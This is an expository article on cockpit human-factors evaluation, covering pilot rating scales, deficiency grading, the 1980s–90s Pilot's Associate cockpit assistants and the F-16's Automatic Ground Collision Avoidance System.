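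All the measurements start from the "design eye position", the point from which a pilot should be able to see the displays and enough of the outside world. The handout puts it 31.5 inches above the seat at the middle of the seat's travel, which is the seated eye height of an average aviator. On a seat with 5 inches of travel, a pilot with seated eye height *h* has to raise it from the bottom by

*s* = 2.5 + (31.5 − *h*) inches

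A pilot with an eye height of 30.5 inches needs to raise the seat 3.5 inches to reach the design position. Pilots with an eye height below 29 inches or above 34 can't reach it. A short pilot who raises the seat to see over the nose also moves away from the pedals, so the test crew has to check vision and reach together.

Testers also need to know their own measurements. If a tester with a 35th-percentile reach straps in tightly and can't touch the switch for dropping external stores in an emergency, aviators with a shorter reach won't be able to either. If the tester can touch it, though, that is little evidence that someone with a shorter reach could. *Abridged Procedural Guide to Aircrew Anthropometric Accommodation Assessment* (Price, 1993) therefore sets out standard procedures based on research and field tests at Patuxent River.

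Some people will not fit even a well-designed cockpit. NAVAIR uses restriction codes to match fully equipped aircrew to the aircraft they can safely operate. The codes prevent dangerous assignments by excluding the person rather than changing the cockpit.

### On the ground, in the simulator and in the air

The crew can find many faults before anyone flies. The handout suggests dividing the cockpit into areas and keeping a form that shows which controls the crew has checked by day and by night, with the harness locked and unlocked, and in emergencies. For a lighting check, the tester sits in full flying kit with an opaque cover over the canopy, waits for their eyes to adapt to the dark, and then turns each light down from bright to off. A common fault is that one instrument goes black while the one next to it is still too bright.

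A simulator adds time pressure and lets the crew repeat failures that would be dangerous in the air. The tester can simulate an engine failure at the same point on ten approaches and compare the results. But a stationary simulator can't reproduce the vertigo from the radio selector, and even one that moves can't hold a pilot at high g for long.

So the crew also flies the task, usually beginning with easy conditions and adding height restrictions, darkness or g in stages. A control that passed on the ground may fail when the harness locks, the glove is thick and the aircraft is shaking. The handout recommends testing the worst case that could occur in operations, such as reaching for an emergency control during a catapult launch.

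### Rating the handling

Two pilots may fly with equal accuracy while one of them works much harder. The Cooper-Harper scale records both how well the pilot does the task and how much effort it takes. George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory set out its standard form in 1969 in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*.

Before the flight, the test team sets two standards for the task, called "desired" and "adequate" performance. Afterwards the pilot goes through a decision tree with three questions, which Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* describes as the heart of the scale:

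1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then picks a number within the group by judging how much "compensation" the task took, which is the extra effort needed to make up for the aircraft's faults. Lower numbers are better.

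In an invented example, a pilot must hold 1,000 feet and 300 knots for three minutes at night while changing a radio channel and typing in a new waypoint. Desired performance means staying within 50 feet and 5 knots of those targets, and adequate means within 100 feet and 10 knots. The pilot stays within 40 feet and 4 knots, but the nose wanders whenever the pilot's attention shifts to the keypad, and keeping it steady takes moderate effort.

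The aircraft is controllable and performance is adequate, so the first two answers are yes. The wandering nose needs improvement, so the third is no, which puts the rating between 4 and 6. The pilot achieved desired performance with moderate compensation, so the rating is 4. If the pilot had met only the adequate standard, with considerable compensation, it would have been 5.

The rating depends on the team's standards as well as on the aircraft. If the team had set desired performance at 20 feet, the same flight would have earned a worse rating. The numbers are also ranks, and the steps between them are not equal. If one pilot gives a 3 and another a 7, an average of 5 matches neither pilot's experience and hides a disagreement that the team should investigate. For this reason, pilots' comments are often more useful than the numbers.

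### Rating the workload

McCloy and colleagues point out that handling is often a small part of a pilot's job. The pilot may spend much more time managing systems and making decisions, and a good Cooper-Harper rating is little help in judging how hard that work is.

Pilots at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, first described their workload in their own words. Roscoe, in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*, recalls that they soon needed a rating scale, which took much trial and error to develop. The resulting Bedford scale borrows the Cooper-Harper decision tree but uses it to rate the pilot's spare capacity.

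| Rating | Cooper-Harper: handling | Bedford: workload |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Satisfactory without improvement | Satisfactory, with capacity to spare |
| 4–6 | Adequate performance, but faults warrant improvement | Tolerable, but too little spare capacity |
| 7–9 | Controllable, but performance inadequate at a tolerable workload | Task possible, but workload not tolerable |
| 10 | Pilot will lose control during part of the task | Pilot abandons the task |

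The pilot finished the invented task and found the workload tolerable, but missed one of two calls from another aircraft. The pilot had little attention left for anything extra, which is a 6 on the Bedford scale.

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, breaks workload into six parts. The pilot rates each from 0 to 100. The pilot then compares the parts in pairs and says which of each pair contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, so the weights add up to 15. The pilot in the invented task might give these answers:

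| Part of the workload | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (0 is perfect) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **950** |

The score is 950 ÷ 15, or about 63. Some researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, here about 52, so a team can compare only scores it calculated the same way. The scale has no universal pass mark, so a 63 becomes useful when the team can compare it with another score, such as a 45 from the same pilots doing the same task with a redesigned keypad.

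Together, the invented ratings suggest that the keypad is the main problem. The aircraft was fairly easy to hold steady, but typing took so much attention that the pilot missed a call. Changing the flight controls might improve the Cooper-Harper rating without fixing the keypad problem.

Some evidence suggests that such scales pick up real differences between tasks. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris had operational F/A-18C pilots fly instrument approaches of varying difficulty in a ground-based training device. They recorded NASA-TLX scores, ratings on a version of the Cooper-Harper scale adapted to measure workload, and the time between heartbeats. All three measures distinguished most of the task conditions.

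A single rating may still be unreliable. McCloy and colleagues warn that pilots who know a similar system may underestimate the workload of a new one, and that a pilot concentrating hard may be least aware of the effort. They also found that people who devise workload surveys often don't define workload for the pilots. Researchers at Bedford knew that opinions could be biased, so they recorded heart rate alongside the ratings for more than 15 years. Heart rate can also mislead, because fear and physical exertion raise it too. These measures don't cover trust, so researchers use separate questionnaires for it.

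### Grading what the crew finds

An evaluation can easily produce a hundred complaints, and fixing them all would cost too much. According to the handout, changing one label on an aircraft already in service costs more than a million dollars, including the changes to the manufacturer's tooling and the Navy's manuals. The crew therefore grades each deficiency by its effect on the mission.

Navy developmental testers have traditionally sorted deficiencies into three grades. A Part I deficiency seriously affects safety, the mission or the crew's ability to do its job, and the programme should correct it. An aircraft can do its job with a Part II deficiency, but correcting it would bring a significant improvement. A Part III deficiency is too costly or impractical to fix in the current aircraft, so designers should avoid it in the next one.

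The crew has to explain how a fault leads to an effect, because a complaint such as "the keypad is awkward" gives an engineer little to work with. For the invented task, a useful report would record that the pilot looked away from the flight instruments for eight seconds to type a waypoint and missed a call while doing so, and that in a real attack the call could have been a missile warning. Looking away for that long would hardly matter in a parked aircraft.

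Severity can be hard to judge from one event. The handout describes a pilot who accidentally moved the landing-gear handle while reaching for a bombing-system switch. He was on a practice bombing run at 500 feet and 0.72 times the speed of sound. The nose wheel came down with a loud noise and heavy vibration, and he thought the engine was failing. He landed safely, but at that height he might not have. The handout suggests warning squadrons about the handle and improving it in the next model. This is cheap but relies on every pilot remembering the warning while busy with a bombing run.

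Other people check the grades before they become official. The *Test Reporting Handbook* (2021) of the Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR, includes a peer review before the letter on deficiencies and risks is final. Review can catch an exaggerated complaint, or a serious problem that the crew has got used to.

### Test pilots and squadron pilots

Developmental testers check a system against its specification, and operational testers find out whether ordinary crews can do the mission with it. A radio might change channels within the specified two seconds and still be unusable for a tired pilot flying in formation at night.

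The Navy's developmental test squadrons belong to the command that buys the aircraft, while its operational test squadrons, as Seapower's *High Achievers* explains, report to OPTEVFOR. This separation gives operational testers less reason to go easy on a programme that is late or over budget.

It also brings in different pilots. Applicants to the test pilot school have typically flown more than 750 military hours, and on the course they fly over a dozen types of aircraft. They learn to notice small faults and describe them precisely, which makes them very good at finding why a cockpit is difficult. They also learn to adapt quickly to unfamiliar controls, so a test pilot can rate a task as easy because of a skill that a new squadron pilot lacks, much as an experienced pilot could have changed radio channels in cloud without crashing.

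A squadron also has pilots who are just out of training, who last practised an emergency months ago, or who came from an aircraft with a different layout. US law defines operational testing partly as determining whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Even operational test crews are often more experienced than typical users, so some problems will appear only when pilots across the fleet fly the aircraft.

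### The rules, and the office that checks

Three documents make most of this work compulsory in the United States. Pentagon instruction 5000.95, in force since April 2022, requires acquisition programmes to plan and carry out human-systems integration, which covers training, staffing and safety as well as the design of controls. MIL-STD-1472 gives design criteria, such as how far apart switches should be and how much force a control may need. The handout refers to edition B and the Air Force text to edition C; edition H appeared in 2020. MIL-STD-46855, whose edition A dates from 2011, covers the process, including analysing the crew's tasks and testing the design with people. It grew out of an earlier specification, MIL-H-46855. The testing sections of that specification were so hard to apply that the Navy paid the Boeing Aerospace Company to write a guide to them in 1976 and 1977.

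Pentagon officials must follow the instruction. A manufacturer must follow the two standards only when its contract cites them, and the buyer can adapt their requirements to the project. Even a cockpit that meets every dimension in MIL-STD-1472 can give the pilot too much to do at once.

In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee operational testing across the services. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapons effective. A major weapon normally can't enter full-rate production until Congress has the report.

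In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, citing a review that had found redundant work. The order left the office's legal duties in place. The services still run the tests, but the office has about half as many people to question test plans, watch flights and check conclusions. The effect on cockpits is hard to measure because major aircraft take years to go from testing to squadrons, and faults the office misses don't appear in its reports. The risk is probably greatest for faults that depend on unusual combinations of crew and conditions, which a test plan can easily leave out.

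### Trusting an aircraft through other people

A squadron pilot reads very few of these reports and checks only a small part of the aircraft before flying it. The pilot relies instead on people who have tested, repaired and inspected the aircraft.

A 2021 U.S. Naval Institute article describes how this works in naval aviation. Before a flight, the crew runs preflight checks and the aircraft's built-in tests. The plane captain, a sailor responsible for preparing that aircraft, signs off on its condition. Pilots trust the aircraft partly because they trust the plane captain, whose training and standards they know. They also gain direct experience over thousands of flying hours.

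In Lee and See's terms, the testers provide evidence about performance and process that the pilot could never gather alone. The sign-off is evidence only that this aircraft is in the condition the testers assumed. The pilot needs both, because even a perfect inspection can't correct a badly placed switch, and a mechanic can still connect a control the wrong way round in a well-tested design.

This kind of trust can fail even when the plane captain has signed for the aircraft and everyone else in the chain has done their job properly. The handout lists false fire warnings among the recurring faults in military aircraft, and a pilot who has seen several may hesitate over a real one.

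The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes a similar chain for uncrewed aircraft. A robotics specialist would check the hardware and software before flight and act as a human contact for the crewed wingman. The check would show that the sensors work and that the aircraft has the correct software, but not how the software would behave in situations that nobody had tested.

The method assumes that the same input gives the same response. A tester repeats a task to learn about the pilot or the design from differences in the results. A plane captain moves a control surface on the ground because it should move the same way in the air. Conventional aircraft don't fully meet this assumption, since parts wear and modes change what a button does, but engineers can usually list the causes and test them.

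The assumption is less reliable for an agent that has learned its behaviour, even if its program always returns the same output for the same input. In flight, the exact input almost never occurs twice. The other aircraft is a little higher, or the turn begins half a second later, and a small difference could lead the agent to choose another manoeuvre. Test crews faced this problem when they flew learned agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Repeating a test point was still useful, but they also needed evidence that the agent would behave similarly in situations close to the ones they had flown.

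## The Pilot's Associate programmes of the 1980s and 1990s

Decades before test crews flew learned agents in the X-62A, engineers tried to build a cockpit assistant from knowledge that people had written down. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the Pilot's Associate programme from 1986 to 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009). The software was meant to analyse a fighter and its surroundings and recommend tactics to the pilot in real time. The Army followed with a helicopter version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which first flew in 1998. Neither became a standard cockpit system.

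*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) defines an associate as a set of aids that together cover roughly the same range of activities as a human expert. An associate takes the initiative when necessary but generally follows the person's lead, and it coordinates its work across everything going on at once. By this definition, a radar that finds targets automatically isn't an associate, because it does one job without reference to what the pilot is trying to achieve.

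### Expert systems in a fighter

*The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the Air Force version as a network of cooperating expert systems, which are programs that store specialists' knowledge, often as "if this, then that" rules, and apply it to particular cases. DARPA also wanted to test the speech processing, knowledge-based software and parallel computers of its Strategic Computing Program on a demanding application.

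*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) lists five subsystems. One assessed the outside world and another assessed the aircraft. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and a mission planner dealt with the effect of those threats on the briefed mission plan. The fifth subsystem was the interface between the other four and the pilot.

The interface's task was difficult because good advice depends on what the pilot is trying to do. An escape route does not help a pilot who has decided to attack. McCoy, an engineer at McDonnell Aircraft, proposed that the software work out the pilot's intent rather than ask, because fighter pilots have little time and a high workload.

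Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell considered the programme's demonstrations the first of such a system. Their paper appears in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, eds., 1995), the proceedings of a 1994 workshop in Cambridge, England. They had spent years building on this work, so they weren't neutral judges. A working demonstration also doesn't show that pilots fight better with the system.

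### The helicopter version

Merkel had already discussed applying the idea to helicopters in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate* (1987). The Army later paid $80 million for a five-year programme, which Miller and Hannen call its largest research and development commitment at the time. Boeing was the prime contractor when the system flew, and Honeywell worked on the part that managed the displays.

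Miller and Riley explain that helicopters made the problem harder in two ways. A helicopter can slow down, stop and hover, so its crew can do tasks in many orders, which makes it harder for the software to identify their plan. The Army's aircraft also had two crew members who swapped tasks. The designers therefore emphasised the crew's goals more than a fixed script, since a goal is usually easier to recognise than the exact plan for reaching it.

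The two systems divided the work in similar ways:

| Job | Pilot's Associate | Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the outside world | Situation assessment | Data fusion, then external situation assessment |
| Monitor the aircraft | System status | Internal situation assessment |
| Plan | Tactics planner and mission planner | Six planners: routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance |
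| Deal with the crew | Pilot-vehicle interface | Cockpit Information Manager, which included the Crew Intent Estimator |

In the helicopter, data fusion combined reports from different sensors and radio links into one picture. The assessment modules worked out what that picture meant for the mission, and the planners suggested what to do.

The modules shared two stores of information. The Context Model held the system's current estimate of the state of the aircraft and the world. The Task Network held every task the crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of doing each. Before take-off, specialists prepared a version of the network for that day's mission. During the flight, the system marked tasks as expected, active or complete based on events and the pilot's actions.

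Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the Cockpit Information Manager worked out a new arrangement for the cockpit:

1. It chose who should do each task, using only combinations of pilot, copilot and automation that the crew had approved in advance.
2. It looked up the information each task required, in order of priority, and assigned each item to a symbol, a sound or a place on a screen.
3. It estimated the workload that the arrangement would give each person.
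4. It scored the arrangement, with penalties for missing information, for departing from what pilots expected and for making the displays unstable.

If there was time, the manager tried other arrangements. When time ran out, it used the one with the best score. Most of these calculations changed nothing that the crew could see.

### A threat on the route

Miller and Hannen illustrate the design with a scenario of about two minutes. The helicopter is flying towards an area it has to reconnoitre. The map covers a wide area and shows the route and the points the crew must pass.

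1. The sensors pick up an unexpected enemy vehicle. Data fusion adds it to the shared picture, which automatically activates a task called "Actions on Contact".
2. The screens change. Each crew member has three, and they now generally show a sensor page, a tactical map and a flight page. The map zooms in on the threat, and symbols for its position and lethal range replace most of the navigation symbols.
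3. The crew manoeuvres to avoid detection, scans the area and reports the contact. If they have approved it beforehand, the software can prepare the report for the copilot's approval or send it alone.
4. The crew begins to act as if it means to attack. The Crew Intent Estimator recognises this and activates the "Attack" task, and a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page.
5. The software recommends a position to fire from and explains its choice with scores on nine of the Army's standard criteria. The scores appear in a window, which the manager moves if it would cover important symbols.
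6. The crew decides whether to use the position, engages the enemy, assesses the damage and leaves.

The helicopter's sensors can't detect some threats, such as rifle fire from the ground, so the Intent Estimator has to infer these attacks from the crew's reaction. It compares the crew's manoeuvres, weapon movements and radio calls with stored patterns, and a good match activates Actions on Contact.

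### What it meant for the pilot to stay in charge

Aircrew at the 1994 workshop would accept an electronic crew member as long as it did not surprise them and they were always in charge. They also did not want to become button-pushers who followed the computer's lead. Boeing (1999) similarly promised that the pilot could accept or reject any action its system suggested, although the system could start actions after contact with the enemy.

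A suggested firing position had no effect until the pilot agreed to it, but the manager changed the displays without waiting for agreement. When it replaced a flight page with a weapons page, the pilot could object only afterwards. On the scale of levels of automation, the suggestion is around level 4 or 5 and the page change is at least level 7. Miller and Hannen accepted this openly, writing that designers might sometimes give up some of the operator's autonomy for a faster reaction.

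Several rules limited how much control the crew gave up. The manager used familiar military display formats rather than generating new ones for each situation. It could give a task to the automation only if the crew had approved that option. Crews could also turn off any display function before or during a mission.

The most unusual safeguard was a row of four small buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main panel. They showed, in words, the system's current estimate of four things:

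- what the mission as a whole was now about
- the pilot's most important task
- the copilot's most important task
- the software's own most important task

If one was wrong, a crew member could press it and select another. The idea came from watching crews. Miller recalls in a chapter on human-machine etiquette that pilots in the project spent nearly a third of their time coordinating their intentions and plans with each other. The buttons let them coordinate with the software in a similar but much simpler way.

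In Lee and See's terms, the buttons gave the crew some evidence about process as well as performance. A pilot who saw the map zoom in unexpectedly could look up and find that the software had inferred an attack, but the buttons didn't show why it had inferred this or how likely the inference was to be right. Eggleston's group of NATO specialists had wanted an assistant's display to separate firm data from judgements based on incomplete information, and ideally to estimate how reliable each item was.

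A second person in the cockpit complicated command. To help the commander, an associate might have to tell the other crew member what to do. Miller and Riley proposed that it serve each person within that person's area of authority and follow the chain of command when the crew members' goals conflicted. It would also have to make clear whether it was passing on a superior's order or making its own suggestion. Otherwise a subordinate might obey a suggestion or ignore an order.

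### Four crews in a simulator

In February and March 1998, four two-person crews tried the system in Boeing's simulator in Mesa, Arizona. Each pilot first had about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator. The crews flew with and without the associate, using the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment each time. This made the comparison fairer than one with an ordinary Apache, where better sensors could also have explained any difference.

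Each crew flew 14 short scenarios, half of them with the associate, and then four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with it and two without. The order varied between crews to reduce the effect of practice. People played the wingmen, the artillery and the operations centre, and the crews chose their own tactics.

After the full missions, the pilots rated the system on scales from 1 to 5. The designers had set an average of 3.5 as the standard for a satisfactory display function. Three of the four they tested met it. The results for the intent estimate and the buttons were:

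| What the pilots rated | Average | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| It started Actions on Contact when appropriate | 4.15 | About "frequently" |
| It started Actions on Contact when the crew meant to continue past the threat | 2.40 | Between "seldom" and "now and then" |
| Usefulness of showing the mission task | 4.4 | Above "of considerable use" |
| Usefulness of showing the pilot's task | 4.3 | Above "of considerable use" |
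| Usefulness of showing the copilot's task | 4.3 | Above "of considerable use" |
| Usefulness of showing the software's task | 4.0 | "Of considerable use" |

The average NASA-TLX workload score was 57 without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Time pressure fell from 62 to 46 and effort from 63 to 49. On a five-point scale, the pilots also rated themselves more than half a point more effective with the associate across four types of mission task.

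The pilots' TLX ratings of their own performance are harder to interpret. The average rose from 35 to 42, which would be slightly worse on the standard scale, where 0 is perfect. The difference was not statistically significant, and Miller and Hannen suggest that the pilots may have judged themselves against what they thought they should achieve with the equipment they had.

All eight pilots left every display function on throughout the full missions. This is useful but not very strong evidence of reliance, because the functions were already on and the pilots knew they were evaluating them.

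The trial also left out important parts of the design. Intent estimation worked only for Actions on Contact, and the designers had neither the time nor the money to include automatic task sharing. Miller and Hannen, who worked for two of the companies building the system, had not finished analysing the objective performance data when they wrote their paper. Their results therefore suggest that eight trained pilots liked the display management and found the work easier, but not that they found more targets or survived more often.

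### When it guessed wrong

Pilots told Miller that early versions offered far more help than necessary. The later version still sometimes started Actions on Contact when the crew wanted to continue along the route, which could remove the navigation symbols they needed from the map.

Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid, because crews ignore many of the threats they meet. Suppose a crew passes 20 contacts and intends to react to four. An estimator that recognises 90 per cent of the real reactions, and wrongly activates in 10 per cent of the other cases, will average 3.6 correct activations and 1.6 wrong ones. About three in ten activations are then wrong, even though the estimator is right 90 per cent of the time. Designers can make it more cautious, but it will then be slower to help, or fail to help, when the crew is under fire.

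The pilots said they had to override or correct the display functions between "seldom" and "now and then", but they rated the system as almost always predictable. Miller and Hannen think this predictability, together with the buttons, may explain why pilots tolerated the mistakes. That seems plausible, since a mistake does less harm when the crew can see its cause and undo it quickly. But every crew that used the associate also had the buttons, so the trial couldn't separate their effect from the rest of the system's.

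Before the flight trials, the designers worked on making window positions more predictable and controlling the map's zoom more finely. They also tried to stop the software from mistaking a deliberate attack for a reaction to an unexpected contact.

### Why neither became standard equipment

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate first flew on 2 October 1998 in a modified AH-64D Apache Longbow. The flight lasted two hours, reached 155 knots and checked that the new cockpit worked in the helicopter (Boeing, 1998). By July 1999 the prototype had flown more than 90 hours, but Boeing (1999) said the technology would need more tests before the Army could field it. The company later reported more than 91 successful sorties in two months at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, along with at least 44 demonstration flights. These figures show that the system could operate outside a simulator, but they include no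 comparison with an ordinary Apache.

These accounts all date from the programme itself, so they can't explain why the Army didn't go on to buy the system. The problems that engineers and aircrew described at the time may have been among the reasons.

Computing power was a limit at first. At the 1994 workshop, software designers said that many parts of an electronic crew member existed but nobody had integrated them, and there was doubt about whether the combined system would run in real time. By 1998 much of such a system had run in a simulator and then in a helicopter. Computing power was therefore probably not the main obstacle by then, although fitting one prototype is much easier than equipping a fleet.

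The work of collecting and encoding knowledge was harder to reduce. Miller and Riley called it perhaps the largest problem in developing an associate, and especially in fielding one. Several modules needed the same facts in different forms, so specialists had to keep all the versions consistent. New weapons and tactics also made old plans less useful. Pilots and squadrons differed so much in their preferences and procedures that Miller and Riley thought a single general-purpose associate could not give substantial help.

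Honeywell tried to automate some of this work. Its software analysed pilots' actions in a simulator to explain how they had achieved a known goal, then turned that explanation into a new plan. This cut the time to add a tactical plan from about a week to about an hour. But Honeywell demonstrated the method mainly on defeating surface-to-air missile sites, a small part of what a fighter pilot does, and someone still had to supply the knowledge the software used to learn.

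An associate's reliability depended on its sensors as well as its reasoning. Nine aircrew who assessed a British counterpart, the Mission Management Aid, worried that its sensor data might not be good enough, partly because of their experience with existing radar warning receivers. An associate that acts on a false radar warning could propose a bad route and rearrange the screens to match, so the same error would affect both its advice and the displays the crew would use to check that advice.

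Acceptance varied with the task. The British aircrew would readily let the machine manage fuel and timing, but nearly all resisted giving it responsibility for the aircraft's position or for electronic warfare. Eight of the nine wanted it to change the route only when told to. The aircrew had watched a prepared demonstration at a workstation and had not flown with the aid, so their answers are first impressions. Eggleston's group had recorded two opposite predictions. One was that pilots would first accept associates in non-critical jobs, such as cross-checking other systems, and the other was that they would accept them most readily where no human could react fast enough to survive. The British answers fit the first prediction better.

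Pilots' dislike alone is unlikely to have stopped the helicopter system, given the high ratings in Boeing's simulator. Riley's experiments with a simple computer game suggest that too much acceptance could also be a problem. Players did two tasks at once and could hand one to automation. More than a third of the airline pilots kept using the automation throughout periods when it was failing, while students soon stopped. Higher workload did not make people rely on it more, which casts some doubt on the idea that busy pilots will hand over work when they most need to.

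The helicopter system also needed a host aircraft. Boeing had named the RAH-66 Comanche, a planned Army scout helicopter, as one candidate, but the Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004.

### What later aircraft inherited

The clearest direct link is to the Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicle, which Boeing was developing with DARPA. Boeing announced in 1999 that it was including the associate's technology in the aircraft. It didn't specify in the announcement which parts it was using, and planning a route for an aircraft without a pilot does not require the display manager or the four buttons.

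Crewed fighters such as the F-22 and F-35 combine data from several sensors into one picture, as the associates did. This resemblance doesn't prove a direct influence, because any fighter with many sensors has the same problem. Sensor fusion is the part of the associate idea that depends least on knowing what the pilot intends. A fused track of an enemy aircraft is useful whether the pilot plans to attack or escape, while an automatic change of display page helps only if the software has inferred the plan correctly.

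*A UAV Pilot's Associate* proposed using the original idea to help people who fly drones from thousands of miles away. The associate would still need to estimate what the pilot intends, but it would have less evidence when the drone is flying itself and the pilot is only watching.

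## Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance on the F-16

When a crash is about to become unavoidable, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 takes over the flight controls, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. The design relies on only one assumption about intent, that the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground, whereas the pilot's associates had to infer what a crew was trying to do and sometimes got it wrong. The US Air Force began using Auto-GCAS in F-16 squadrons in 2014.

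Investigators call it "controlled flight into terrain" when a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't respond in time. The pilot may be busy with something else, disoriented in cloud and mistaking a dive for level flight, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

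### How the recovery works

The system works in five steps, which Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) set out in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
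4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If one is, it flies a recovery at the last second and returns control as soon as the threat has passed.

The computer models the recovery as well as the aircraft's current path, and acts when a recovery that began any later might not clear the terrain. A path that ends in the ground isn't enough reason to act, because every dive attack points the aircraft at the ground.

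The system rolls the aircraft quickly to wings-level, then pulls 5 g. It rolls first because pulling hard while upside down would make the aircraft descend faster. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, although Defence Blog notes that there is an override. Pilots can also switch the system off.

Engineers began developing the first version of the system in 1984 on a research F-16. It used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below and so can't detect a ridge ahead. Between 1990 and 1992 they switched to a digital map, which covers ground the aircraft hasn't reached yet.

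### Why warnings had failed

Fighters already had systems that warned the pilot to pull up, but Niedober and colleagues give three reasons why these weren't enough. The systems produced so many unnecessary warnings that some pilots turned them off. They could not help a pilot who was unconscious or badly disoriented. Even an alert pilot might misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre.

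Warnings had done a lot of good in aviation as a whole. But a 2005–2006 study for the Pentagon found that the rate of ground collisions among American fighter and attack aircraft had not changed despite numerous new warning systems. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large reduction would need a system that could itself fly the aircraft out of danger.

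### Three rules in order of priority

The designers of Auto-GCAS worked from three rules and ranked them:

1. Do no harm: the system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.
2. Do not impede: it must not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collision.

Avoiding collisions is the system's lowest priority, mainly because it protects nobody if pilots turn it off. Suppose one version prevents 98 per cent of crashes when it is on, and pilots leave it on for 95 per cent of dangerous flights. It prevents about 93 per cent of crashes overall. A more cautious version prevents 99.5 per cent when it is on, but it pulls up unnecessarily so often that pilots use it on only 70 per cent of those flights, so it prevents about 70 per cent overall. These numbers are invented, but pilots' habit of turning off the older warnings suggests that the problem is real.

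An unnecessary pull-up can also be dangerous. A fighter flying low to hide from enemy radar becomes exposed if it suddenly climbs.

### The nuisance budget

A nuisance activation is a warning or automatic action that the pilot considers unnecessary or too early. To avoid these, the designers had to find out what pilots meant by "too early". Engineers had tried to define it as a height above the ground, but in 1997 an American and Swedish team defined it as a time.

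Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up manually when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped the team spot pull-ups that began sooner or later than the pilot intended. The results suggested that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it used a large part of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The computer has to start early enough to allow for errors in the map, the navigation and its model of the recovery, and all these allowances must fit within this 1.5-second "nuisance budget".

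An example shows how little room this leaves. An F-16 is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 250 metres per second, about 490 knots, with its wings level. Gravity works against the pull, so 5 g gives about 4 g of net turning acceleration, or 39 m/s². If the speed stays constant, the aircraft follows part of a circle with radius

*R* = *V*² / *a* = 250² / 39 ≈ 1,600 m

and the height it loses before it is level is

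*R*(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 m

Before the pull begins, the aircraft descends *V* sin 30° = 125 m every second, so starting the pull one second earlier means starting it 125 m higher.

The last possible moment to start a recovery comes at 210 m above the ground. Pilots will accept a recovery that starts up to 1.5 seconds before that, at about 400 m. But earlier research found that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a warning would have to sound at about 460 m, half a second earlier than pilots will accept.

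The same calculation for other dives, all at 250 metres per second, gives these approximate heights:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Earliest recovery pilots accept | Lowest height for a useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 25 m | 90 m | 110 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 400 m | 460 m |
| 60° | 800 m | 1,120 m | 1,230 m |

The figures leave out the time needed to roll and build up g, so a real recovery would have to start higher. They still show why a fixed height doesn't work, since a system that always acted at 400 m would annoy the pilot in the shallow dive and act far too late in the steep one. In every row, the warning also has to come before the pilot would accept a recovery. Niedober and colleagues concluded that a nuisance-free warning system was impossible, and that designers had to remove the pilot's reaction time by automating the recovery.

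### Thirty years from research aircraft to squadron

The system worked long before the Air Force bought it. In 1996 the development team ran out of Air Force money and looked for foreign partners, which is how Sweden became involved. In 1998 the team tested a version that covered the F-16's full range of flight conditions, but squadrons did not have it until 2014.

Part of the delay was cultural. Slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), published by the air-safety investigators' society ASASI, describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Decision-makers often gave combat systems priority over safety systems. In interviews for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues heard that some still believed good pilots don't crash. One saying was that these crashes weed out the weak. Supporters responded by presenting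 Auto-GCAS as a way to improve combat capability as well as safety.

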